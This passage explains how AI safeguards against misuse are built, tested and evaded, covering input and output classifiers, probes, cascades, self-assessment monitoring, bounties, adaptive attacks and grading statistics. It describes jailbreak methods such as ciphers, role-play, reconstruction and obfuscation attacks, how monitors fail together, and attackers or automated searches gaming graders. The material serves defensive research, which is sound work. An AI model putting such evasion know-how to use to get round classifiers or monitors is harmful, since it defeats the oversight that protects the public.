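1. They had a language model without safety training write requests covering the rules, then write harmful and harmless answers to them. An ordinary model would have refused much of this work.
2. They multiplied the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. A language model also invented new attacks from descriptions of old ones.
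3. They added harmless material from contractors, so that the classifiers would also learn what ordinary use looks like.
4. They fine-tuned one language model to label requests and another to label answers.

Most steps after writing the first list of rules are automated, so the developer can respond to a new threat by adding a rule, generating new examples and retraining the classifier.

The input classifier reads the whole request before the model answers. It also learns to block requests that set up a private code, because the output classifier could not interpret an answer written in that code.

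The output classifier has a harder task, since users expect to see an answer appear as the model writes it. After every token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off once the estimate passes a threshold. An answer that begins "To make mustard" should score low, and the score should jump if the next word is "gas". To train the classifier to do this, the researchers minimised

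λ · N + Σₜ BCE( y, pₜ )

- y is 1 if the full answer is harmful and 0 if it is not.
- pₜ is the classifier's estimate after t tokens.
- BCE, binary cross-entropy, is the penalty for a wrong estimate. It equals −log pₜ for a harmful answer and −log(1 − pₜ) for a harmless one, so confident mistakes cost the most.
- N is the ordinary penalty for predicting the next token badly, and λ sets its weight. It keeps the classifier from drifting too far from normal language.

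A live system cannot undo a decision to stop an answer. Over the first three quarters of training, the researchers therefore gradually replaced the classifier's estimate at each token, pₜ, with its highest estimate so far. A false alarm early in a harmless answer then also counts against the classifier at every later token.

### Results of the first version

The best-known results come from two different versions of the system. The first was a prototype that put robustness ahead of everything else and refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Anthropic ran a bug bounty against this prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a single technique that would get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively participated. The participants knew how the system was built and spent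 an estimated 4,720 hours on it, with a plausible range of about 3,200 to 7,400.

None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Nine contained such answers to more than six. In most of the high-scoring reports, participants had exploited the automated grader. Some reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others drew out very long answers that scored points through length. One report looked like a complete success until the researchers found a software fault that let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer. Because the classifier had correctly flagged the answer, retraining it would not have fixed the fault.

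Most of the protection came from the classifiers. On a sample of the participants' prompts, a model without safety training gave harmful answers about 16% of the time, and safety training reduced this only to 14%. Adding the input classifier cut it to 2%, and also adding the output classifier cut it to 0.5%. The starting figure is low, probably because participants had already watered down many of their questions to get past the classifiers.

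The first version refused 44% of traffic, too much for a practical service. For the second version, the researchers used smaller classifiers, a longer list of allowed content and rules about chemical weapons only. This version reduced the share of synthetic jailbreak prompts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%, and increased the computation required by 23.7%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points (19 conversations), which was not statistically significant, though people asking about chemistry noticed the difference more. The increase was small partly because the rules covered only chemical weapons. When the researchers applied the same improvements to rules covering all four kinds of weapon, the classifiers mistakenly blocked about 1.74% of ordinary traffic.

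In February 2025 Anthropic put a system with chemical weapons rules online for a week and invited anyone to attack it. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 exchanges and roughly 3,700 hours of work. The system held for five days. In the last two days, four participants got detailed answers to all eight questions. Anthropic judged one of their methods a universal jailbreak and another borderline. The most successful approaches were ciphers, role-play, harmless words in place of chemical names, and prompt injection.

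Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker would have to try the recipe to find out. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week. However, a real attacker can take longer than a week.

A system with a 4.4% jailbreak success rate can still have a universal jailbreak, because the rate is an average over thousands of prompts, while a universal jailbreak requires only one technique that keeps working. Sharma and colleagues focused on universal jailbreaks because a dangerous project takes many steps. Their most successful participant got full answers to six of the ten questions. If an attacker had that same 60% chance of getting good advice at each of ten independent steps, they would get good advice on all ten only about 0.6% of the time. A universal jailbreak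 removes this protection, since a technique that works on the first step will probably work on the tenth.

### Judging the question and the answer together

*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes two kinds of attack, found in further testing, that separate input and output classifiers handled badly. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker scatters pieces of a forbidden question through harmless text and has the model put them back together. In an obfuscation attack, the attacker has the model disguise its answer, for instance by referring to laboratory chemicals as food flavourings.

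These tricks give the attacker worse answers, because the model has to keep up a disguise while answering. Claude Opus 4 normally got 74.2% of the questions right on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science, but it got 49% under one attack of this kind and 32.3% under another. The gap between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces accuracy much less.

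An exchange classifier reads the request first, then checks the answer alongside it in batches of tokens as the model writes. With the request as context, the classifier can recognise that a paragraph about food flavourings is in coded language that the request set up.

The researchers counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got more than five of eight questions answered with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. Attackers found 13 such jailbreaks in 695,000 queries against the older design, and two in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. The rate roughly halved, but this could be chance. At the old rate, attackers would be expected to find about four in 226,000 queries, and they would find two or fewer about one time in five. The two systems also guarded different models, though the researchers doubt that this mattered much.

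The exchange classifier was larger than the model that checked answers in the older design, which raised the cost of the safeguards by 50%.

### Probes that read the model's internal activity

A separate classifier has to process the whole conversation from scratch, although the guarded model has just done so. A probe reuses that work. It reads the model's activations, the internal numbers that circuit breakers also act on, and turns them into a probability of harm:

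p = σ( w · a + b )

- a is the list of activations at one token, and w is a list of learned weights of the same length.
- w · a multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. b is a learned constant.
- σ converts the total, called the score, into a number between 0 and 1.

Running probes takes almost no computation. For a model with 27 billion parameters, a probe on every layer takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

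Training a probe to judge an unfinished answer is hard because the label applies to the whole exchange. A harmful answer and a harmless one may open with the same paragraph. Ordinary training would then push the probe towards estimating a 50% chance of harm for that paragraph, although nothing in it is dangerous.

First, they averaged the score over 16 tokens so that a single odd token could not trigger a block. If fifteen tokens score −4 and one scores 8, the average is −3.25, or a probability of about 4%. The odd token alone would have given more than 99.9%.

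Second, they weighted the penalty at each token t by

exp( zₜ ) / Σₛ exp( zₛ )

where zₜ is the averaged score at that token and the sum runs over every token s in the exchange. Take two points in an exchange with scores of −3 and 3. The second gets 99.75% of the weight. In a harmful exchange, training therefore leaves the innocent opening alone and works on the part that gave the answer away. In a harmless exchange, most of the penalty falls on the probe's most confident false alarm, which is the mistake that would have interrupted a real user.

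The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming. It let through about 1.4% of the attacks, almost as few as a separate classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, but it flagged harmless scientific requests more often. Averaging the probe's score with that classifier's worked best. This beat combining two separate classifiers, apparently because the probe and the classifier differed more than two classifiers did in which exchanges they rated as suspicious.

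Anthropic also argues that an attacker can manipulate a model's final output much more easily than its internal activity. That may be right, but researchers made a similar argument for circuit breakers, and others challenged it shortly afterward.

### The cost of a cascade

A cascade runs a cheap check on everything and a costlier check only on what the first one finds suspicious. Its average cost is

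c₁ + q · c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two checks and q is the share of traffic that goes on to the second. If the first check costs 0.5% of the model's own computing and passes 5% of traffic to one that costs 25%, the average is 0.5% + 0.05 × 25% = 1.75%. Running the costlier check on everything would cost 25%. The saving depends on q, though. If the first check passed on 20% of traffic, the average would rise to 5.5%.

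The first check in Anthropic's first cascade was a language model rather than a probe. It used about a third as much compute as the second check and passed on roughly 10% of traffic. Average compute was therefore 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times that of running the second check on all traffic, and the first check accounted for 77% of it. Replacing the first check with a probe removed most of the remaining compute.

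In the final system, a probe scores every exchange. When that score crosses a threshold, a classifier built on Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange, and the system decides whether to flag it using a weighted average of the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe. Anthropic ran this system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic throughout December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic. According to Anthropic, the system adds roughly 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4.

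The table compares the four designs. The cost column sets the older design at 100.

| Design | Relative cost | High-risk jailbreaks found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

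The final design clearly uses less compute, but its other improvements are less certain. Anthropic reports an 87% drop in the refusal rate, measured against the 2025 system's 0.38%. Compared with the version of the older design in the table, which had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, the drop is about a third. Both designs in between had slightly lower refusal rates than the final one.

The last row also rests on a single high-risk jailbreak in an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks. At the older design's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced between three and four such jailbreaks on average, but would still have produced one or none about 12% of the time by chance. No participant found a universal jailbreak for the cascade of two classifiers either, but *Constitutional Classifiers++* notes that experts outside the bounty found some, with considerable effort and automated tools.

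A weakness of a cascade is that an attack the first check misses never reaches the second. If the first check forwards 98% of attacks and the second catches 95% of those, the pair catches about 93%, fewer than the second check would have caught alone. Developers therefore set the first check to flag inputs readily, since a false alarm at that stage uses some extra computing but does not interrupt the user.

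OpenAI has described a cascade whose first check is a fast classifier that looks only at the topic, such as whether the content relates to biology. Content that matches goes to a second check that uses more compute. Anthropic's first check instead looks for signs of harm or a jailbreak attempt. To get past a topic check, an attacker has to hide the subject altogether, which is probably harder than hiding a bad intention. But harmless content on the topic, such as biology homework, also goes to the second check. The extra compute is manageable for a subject that few users ask about, and much less so for programming, where q would be large.

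The unofficial summary of Google's safety framework mentions monitoring and the patching of jailbreaks, but it doesn't give enough detail to compare Google's live filters with those of the other two companies.

### How much protection several layers give

Each layer of defence can stop an attack by itself, whereas in a cascade the first check determines what reaches the second. If three layers each miss 10% of attacks and fail independently, together they miss only 0.1%, but research has found that AI safeguards do not fail independently.

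Even a modest overlap in the attacks that the layers miss undoes most of the benefit of combining them. Suppose that 4% of attacks use a disguise that defeats all three layers, and that each layer independently misses 6.25% of the rest. Each layer still misses 10% of attacks overall, but about 4% now get past all three, which is 40 times the 0.1% that would if the layers were fully independent. Testing any one layer gives 10% in both cases, so a developer has to attack the whole system to tell them apart.

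The 4% is also likely to rise. It is the share of attackers who use the disguise today, and the others will switch to it once they hear about it.

False positives add up across layers. Three layers that each block 0.1% of harmless requests will together block nearly 0.3% if their mistakes rarely overlap. A developer wants layers that miss different attacks but wrongly block the same harmless requests, and has limited control over either.

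### What a review of the records adds

A live classifier must decide within moments, usually from a single conversation. Someone reviewing the records can compare thousands of conversations and notice that one customer has asked for the parts of a project separately or that many new accounts are sending similar questions.

Records also let a developer check old traffic with newer tools. When Anthropic discovered that its biological weapons classifiers had not been running on contractors' conversations, it still had the transcripts. The Next Web reports that the company used a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, to scan everything people had typed during the affected period. The scan marked 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from deliberate red-teaming, and 62 came from neither. Staff read those 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming transcripts,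 and found a handful that were potentially dual use but no clearly concerning misuse.

A review like this is possible only if the provider keeps the data, and some business customers use AI services on the condition that their data is not kept. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for Mythos-class models applies even to traffic through other companies' platforms. The company promised to use the data only for safety and not for training, to log every time a person looks at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. Thirty days of data is enough to piece together a quick campaign, but if an attacker spread a project over six months, only about a sixth of it would be on record at any time, apart from whatever Anthropic had already flagged.

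A hospital or law firm may not accept even a month of stored conversations, which could also attract thieves. In November 2026 Anthropic opened a public test of an alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that the system looks for misuse spread over many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud storage. This suits a customer worried about a rogue employee or a stolen key, but is more awkward when the customer is the one misusing the model.

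### Self-assessment

A dedicated safety model can look for the few bad conversations among millions by rereading each one alongside the rules, but this is very expensive. In the self-assessment method that Zhang and colleagues published in October 2026, the system adds a short hidden instruction after each of Claude's responses, and Claude replies with a brief structured verdict. Because the results of processing the conversation are still in memory, Claude only has to read the instruction and write a few tokens.

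On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful and 94% of those it labeled high priority, with a false positive rate of 1%. These percentages measure agreement with another AI system, so they don't capture misuse that both systems miss.

*每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网), says the method needs less than 2% extra computing. According to the report, Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview as a teacher, which applied the full safety rules and wrote example assessments for Claude to imitate. This stage trained Claude only on the assessments, not on the conversations preceding them, so that it would not learn to imitate harmful material. Reinforcement learning then rewarded Claude for matching the teacher's judgments, including whether a conversation was harmful,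 what kind of harm it involved and how urgent it was.

Larger models did much better. In a test of four sizes at the same 1% false positive rate, the smallest found about 16% of violations and the largest 96%. The method also seems to work on harms it wasn't trained on. When the researchers removed every example of fraud from the training data, the model still found more than 80% of fraud cases. A conventional classifier usually has much less information for detecting a harm that was missing from its training data.

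A 1% false positive rate would be too high for a system that blocked requests. In the earlier example of a service with 10 million conversations a day, 100 of them malicious, self-assessment would flag 78 of the malicious ones and about 100,000 harmless ones, more than any team could read. Ifeng reports that Anthropic instead groups the flags by organisation every day and sends the accounts with several serious flags to its safety staff.

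Grouping works because one account rarely collects many false alarms by chance. Suppose an honest customer has 50 conversations a day, each with an independent 1% chance of a flag. That customer would collect five or more flags about one day in 7,000. An attacker with 50 malicious conversations would collect about 39. But false alarms are not independent, since a security researcher whose daily work resembles an attack may set off the flag repeatedly. The people most likely to be sent to a reviewer by mistake are therefore the specialists whom the live classifiers already inconvenience.

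The method has found cases that other tools missed. One customer's account had produced more than 100,000 violations involving child abuse, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In September the method led Anthropic to a group using Claude Code to automate romance and investment scams.

A prompt that fools the model may also fool its self-assessment, so self-assessment and trained refusals are two layers that may well fail together. O’Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, points out that a small separate classifier may grasp less of the context than the main model does but is at least isolated from the jailbreak that fooled the main model.

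Anthropic's own test gives the objection some support. When the researchers used self-assessment to block attacks live, attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%. Ifeng explains that attackers can see which wording triggered a live block, so they can keep adjusting it until something works. If the verdict is instead reviewed later, attackers may still fool the review, but they cannot find out whether they have. Keeping the verdict from attackers does not make the model's judgement any more independent, so O'Shei's expectation that companies will keep separate controls alongside self-assessment seems sensible.

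### Restricting and closing accounts

When a review finds misuse, the provider can act against the account as well as the request. Anthropic may temporarily make its filters more sensitive for users who repeatedly break its rules, and lift the restriction after a period with few or no violations. Stricter filters may inconvenience honest users flagged by mistake, but those users keep their accounts. C# Corner's *Safeguarding Claude*, a summary of the company's enforcement work, also lists warnings and account termination.

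Closing an account stops an attacker who has invested in it, at least for a while. It also keeps the provider from watching what the attacker does next, so investigators may want to learn how an operation works before they shut it down. In every case in its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic disrupted the activity and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. It also shared information with the authorities and other companies where appropriate.

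A banned user can open another account or steal one. Distillation efforts already routinely use thousands of fake accounts. One account can also hide many users, as with the life sciences platform that used Claude alongside a competitor's model. Closing that account would cut all of them off from Claude, but they could still use the other model.

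## Testing the safeguards before release

Before release, the developer has to find out how hard its safeguards are to beat, usually by having people and programs attack them. The developer first decides which requests the system must not answer, then chooses testers and gives them access. The testers attack, someone grades the answers they obtained, and the developer repairs the weaknesses and tests again. Developers vary in how much of this they do and how much they publish.

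### Choosing the forbidden requests

Testers need a list of requests that the system should refuse, and a badly chosen list can make the results unreliable. If a request is harmful only because of its stated purpose, an attacker can leave the purpose out. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks how to obtain a gun to shoot into a crowd. If that person doesn't mention the shooting, the question has many lawful answers.

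In July 2026, the nonprofit FAR.AI compared the safeguards on leading models. Timm and colleagues, who work with FAR.AI, prepared 180 technical requests for information that has little or no legitimate use, whatever reason the user gives, and 180 plainer requests with an obviously harmful purpose. Equal numbers of requests covered chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks.

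A jailbroken DeepSeek model drafted the technical requests, and two specialists rated each one. The specialists agreed less about chemistry and explosives than about the other fields, because procedures in those two fields are often used in industry and teaching too. So the researchers also checked that the models refused the requests without a jailbreak. Otherwise, testers can count ordinary answers as jailbreaks. The UK AI Security Institute has found that some systems answer some malicious requests without being jailbroken.

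Test results also depend on the length of the task. FAR.AI sent its attacks as chat messages and scored the text replies, which suits a question about a chemical. But a cyberattack usually takes many steps with software tools, and each step is another chance for a safeguard to interrupt it. Before Fable 5's launch, outside organisations tried long tasks of this kind and found no universal jailbreak, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one. Anthropic's own 400-turn automated test used mostly simple tasks, such as encrypting files on a remote server. Anthropic warned that these did not represent real hacking and said it had not yet seen a successful jailbreak on more complex and realistic tasks.

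### Giving testers enough access

A tester who starts with only a customer's account imitates most attackers fairly well, but finds weaknesses slowly. The tester sees only that a request failed and has to guess which layer stopped it.

OpenAI has said that it gave testers at the UK AI Security Institute unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with certain guardrails removed, and its internal guidance on biological misuse. The testers could also read the chain of thought of the models that monitor conversations, which helped them find vulnerabilities faster. OpenAI switched off some safeguards and some enforcement during the tests so that the testers could examine parts of the system separately.

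SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of the model with several sets of safeguards. With the biology classifiers off, an early version rarely refused requests from a benchmark on evading screening, though earlier OpenAI models had refused them under the same conditions. With the full safeguards on, the model refused every time. Testing through a customer's account would therefore not have revealed that the layer of safeguards beneath the classifiers had almost stopped working on these requests.

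Special access also makes the results harder to interpret. An expert who can read the monitor's reasoning and whose account cannot be banned may find in six hours a jailbreak that a criminal would need weeks to find. Such tests help a developer find things to fix, but they give a poor estimate of how much effort an attack would take an outsider.

### Attacks by experts

Experts are good at finding weaknesses that nobody has thought of because they can change their approach as they learn how a system behaves. The UK AI Security Institute measures safeguards partly by how long its own staff take to find such weaknesses.

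In its 2025 trends report, the institute compared two leading systems released six months apart. Its testers looked for a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on each. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in the older system, but more than seven hours to develop a new jailbreak for the newer one. The institute expected a novice to need far longer to develop a similar attack.

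This is about a fortyfold increase, but between only two systems, in one of the most heavily defended fields. The institute found it much easier to jailbreak systems for other kinds of misuse, and basic, widely available techniques still worked on some recent ones. It also compared models' general ability with their resistance to attack and found almost no relationship (R² = 0.097, where 1 would be a perfect fit), so a developer can't assume that a more capable model will be harder to jailbreak. The institute attributes the differences in resistance mostly to how much effort each company puts into its defences.

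More recent cybersecurity tests show that experts can still get past the strongest safeguards. According to The Decoder, the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step tasks. The security company Penligent, summarising OpenAI's system card for the next model, GPT-5.6, reports that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some of them within hours.

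These times can't be compared with the seven hours from 2025 to show a trend, because the earlier test was about biology. They also depend on who did the work. A different team might have needed two hours or twenty, and few teams are this skilled.

### Bounties and public contests

A bug bounty brings in people the developer would not have thought to hire, and the developer pays only for results. Anthropic's bounty for Fable 5 produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing. But hours are a crude measure of a bounty, because they don't reflect how skilled or motivated the participants were.

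People who attack AI models in a public contest can differ widely in how often they succeed. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models and pays the public to attack them, reports that 4,508 people took part in a November 2026 contest and 1,179 of them broke a model at least once. Those who succeeded produced 157,308 breaks, an average of about 133 each. Some of the others probably gave up after a few messages. Even so, a bounty that missed a few hundred of the most persistent people would have found far fewer breaks.

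A bounty also depends on people reporting the jailbreaks they find. Someone who finds one has a reason to keep quiet if selling or using it would be worth more to them than the prize. If no one reports a jailbreak, the developer cannot tell whether nobody found one or somebody kept it secret.

### Automated attacks

A program can try far more attacks than any group of people. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100 GPU, a widely used data-centre chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. A single A100 would have needed about 80 years. Anthropic's tests of its biology classifiers showed that automated search can also do better than people.

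Outsiders can do this as well. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

An automated search for jailbreaks has to score each attempt to decide which ones to keep. It may learn to earn high scores without getting useful answers, as some human participants in Anthropic's bounty program did. The search also makes many failed attempts, which live monitoring would have a good chance of noticing. A jailbreak found with enforcement switched off therefore proves that the weakness exists, but not that a criminal could find it the same way without getting caught.

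### Grading the answers

The simplest measure of a test's results is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that get past the safeguards. To calculate it, testers have to define success. Counting every answer that isn't a refusal overstates the rate, because a model may agree to a request and then write something vague, wrong or off topic. Researchers call these answers empty jailbreaks. StrongREJECT, the 2024 test on which OpenAI's o1 scored 0.88, came with a grader that gives such answers low scores.

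A jailbreak can also make the model worse at the task, which Nikolić and colleagues called the "jailbreak tax" in 2025. For example, some disguises made Claude Opus 4 do worse on a science test.

Recent evidence suggests that developers can't rely on the tax as an extra safeguard. Timm and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which the tax disappears as models become more capable. The UK AI Security Institute says its universal jailbreaks extract information almost as accurate as a similarly capable model would give with no safeguards. The jailbreaks it found in GPT-5.6 also appeared not to reduce the model's performance on public hacking tests.

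FAR.AI's grading shows what a careful automated procedure involves. For each request, the researchers wrote a list of the harmful details that a useful answer might contain. A language model then gave every answer three scores between 0 and 1:

- Compliance: how fully the answer helps with the harmful request. It had to reach 0.75.
- Relevance: whether the answer addresses what the attacker wanted. It also had to reach 0.75.
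- Content: the share of the listed harmful details that the answer contains. It had to reach 0.5, because a dangerous answer need not include everything on the list.

An attempt counted as a success only if it passed on all three. The content score ignored harmless details, so a safe overview of the subject would not count.

The researchers then graded 600 answers by hand to check the automated grader. It had wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes. Missing that many successes can change a result that depends on a threshold. FAR.AI called a jailbreak universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one field. If a technique really worked on 95% of them and the grader missed successes evenly, the grader would record a success rate of about 0.95 × 76.4% = 73%, and the technique would not count as universal. FAR.AI acknowledges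 that its data may contain more jailbreaks than it reported.

FAR.AI's grading checked whether answers were specific and usable, but it did not test their accuracy or measure uplift. Checking accuracy requires specialists, and testers cannot try dangerous instructions to see whether they work. Testers with access to a model without safeguards can at least compare the jailbroken answer with that model's answer.

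A grader should also check how a system handles harmless requests, because a system that refused everything would score perfectly on any test of jailbreaks. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (1 December 2026) introduces an index that gives higher scores to models that refuse harmful requests and still answer harmless ones. The index draws on four public evaluations and a new one that tests whether refusals hold under common jailbreak techniques.

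### Repairing and retesting

Once testers report a jailbreak, OpenAI reproduces it, puts a fix in place and tests again. The hard part is deciding what to fix. Blocking the exact prompt is quick, but an attacker may get around this by changing a few words. A better fix addresses whatever made the prompt work, and the retest should include variations the developer has not seen.

SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra shows how little time there can be to test safeguards before release. The organisation got access on 26 October 2026 and sent OpenAI its preliminary findings four days later. On 6 November it received updated versions, and the model that had rarely refused now refused every request on the task. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November. About three weeks was enough to find and repair one weakness, but OpenAI had four days to address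 anything in the final report.

After the UK AI Security Institute jailbroke GPT-5.5, OpenAI updated the safeguards several times. The institute could not check how well the final safeguards worked because the deployed version had a configuration problem. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reproduced and fixed the jailbreaks reported before launch, but the institute expected further red-teaming to uncover similar ones.

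A fix for a jailbreak may not carry over to the next model. *GPT-5.2 Initial Trust and Safety Assessment*, from the testing-software company Promptfoo, notes that in OpenAI's own results, GPT-5.2 Instant scored 0.878 on a jailbreak test based on StrongREJECT, down from 0.976 for GPT-5.1 Instant. Developers check for such declines with regression tests, which repeat old attacks on new versions. OpenAI did this for GPT-6 Astra with jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing, then ran new rounds with its latest automated attackers to look for weaknesses that the old attacks would miss.

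### FAR.AI's comparison of four developers

Most developers compare a model with its own predecessor, which shows whether the model has improved but not whether a rival does better. FAR.AI ran the same attacks on the leading models of four companies. It collected 67 techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums, and wrote software to combine them. The techniques could be combined in more than 100 million ways, so the researchers tested 1,000 random combinations and another 500 that an experienced red-teamer put together.

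Trying all 1,500 combinations on all 360 requests with four models would have taken more than two million attempts. FAR.AI therefore began with eight requests in each field and dropped any combination that worked on fewer than half of them. It tested the remaining combinations on 24 new requests under the same rule, and then on the full set of 72 in each field. A combination that works 75% of the time would fail the first screen by chance only about 3% of the time, so the shortcut probably discarded few highly effective combinations.

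The results fell into two groups.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert combinations | Estimated average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |

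The costs assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the organisation's own summary, says they measure how hard a jailbreak is to find, not what anyone would pay for one. They are still useful for comparison. If all four models can give the help an attacker wants, the attacker can use one of the two that are cheap to jailbreak, which partly undoes the protection on the two that are expensive to jailbreak.

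The expert's combinations worked far more often than the random ones, but the two methods' success rates rose and fell almost together across the two weaker models and five fields, with a rank correlation of 0.93. A developer could therefore use a cheap random search to find where its safeguards are weakest before paying experts to look more closely.

Ten of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3, but none were on Grok 4.5. In the other four fields, the newer model had about as many universal jailbreaks as the older one, or more. The developer had apparently strengthened the biology defences and left the others largely unchanged.

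### Why a fixed list of attacks misleads

Resisting every attack in a fixed list is much easier than resisting an attacker who adapts, particularly if the developer has trained the model on the list, directly or by accident.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. The researchers, who included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, chose an attack suited to each defence, gave it plenty of computing power and let it adjust to the defence's responses. They also ran a contest with more than 500 human participants. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

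Researchers tested 12 defences and concluded that none was robust against strong adaptive attacks. Two of the defences, designed to stop prompt injection, let through as few as 1% of the attacks on a standard list, but an automated search that adapted to them succeeded more than 95% of the time. The 12 also included circuit breakers, which had looked very strong in their first round of tests.

There are two reasons not to apply the 90% figure directly to a commercial system. The researchers tested each defence in isolation, whereas companies combine several. They also ignored the resources an attack required, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all. A developer about to release a model also needs to know how long breaking its defences would take and whether anyone would notice.

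FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but the UK AI Security Institute found one in GPT-5.5 in six hours and several in GPT-5.6 before its launch. The results differ partly because the institute's experts could adjust their attacks as they went. FAR.AI wrote its attacks in advance and left out any method that adjusts to the model's replies, mainly because such methods cost too much to run at this scale. OpenAI had also fixed the jailbreaks reported in GPT-5.6 by the time FAR.AI tested it. FAR.AI presents its test as a minimum standard, and failing it is more informative than passing. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to block attacks that other companies' defences already stop.

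Keeping benchmark questions secret helps somewhat. Gray Swan keeps its questions private so that they stay out of training data, and uses its public contests to collect new attacks. But even a secret benchmark goes out of date unless someone keeps adding to it.

### What a success rate means over many attempts

Gray Swan reports the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon had 5.7% and 6.2%. An attacker who tries more than once has a higher chance of succeeding.

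If each attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At a success rate of 1.4% per attempt against Astra's chemical safeguards, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.986¹⁰⁰, or about 76%. The table gives the same calculation for all four rates.

| Model and field | Chance per attempt | At least one break in 10 attempts | At least one break in 100 attempts | Attempts for an even chance |
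|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, chemical | 1.4% | 13% | 76% | about 49 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, biological | 2.9% | 25% | 95% | about 24 |
| Gemini 4 Neon, chemical | 5.7% | 44% | 99.7% | about 12 |
| Gemini 4 Neon, biological | 6.2% | 47% | 99.8% | about 11 |

After 100 attempts the four are fairly close, because nearly every attacker eventually gets through. The last column shows the difference between them better. An attacker needs about four times as many attempts against Astra's chemical safeguards as against Neon's, and each extra attempt gives the developer another chance to notice the attack.

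The 76% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts assumes that the attempts are independent, which real attempts are not. The chance could be as low as 1.4% if a request that fails once always fails, or higher than 76% if the attacker learns from each refusal. The calculation also assumes that the attacker keeps the account for all 100 attempts, but someone who keeps asking about chemical weapons would probably lose it. A single success is also not a universal jailbreak, which would work on many different requests.

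The rates depend heavily on the attacks in the test. In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, the earlier GPT-6 Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of requests, six times the rate Gray Swan found for its successor in chemical tests. The two percentages alone do not show whether the difference comes from the models, the subject or the difficulty of the attacks. Comparisons within a single test are much more reliable. In Gray Swan's November contest, for example, the rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

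A test that finds no breaks at all does not show that the rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no break in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives

p ≈ 3 / n

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol among 1,000 random combinations from a pool of more than 100 million. If more than about 0.3% of the pool were universal jailbreaks, a sample of that size would have included at least one more than 95% of the time, so the true rate is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. Some 300,000 combinations in the pool could therefore still be universal jailbreaks. The limit also doesn't cover attacks outside the pool.

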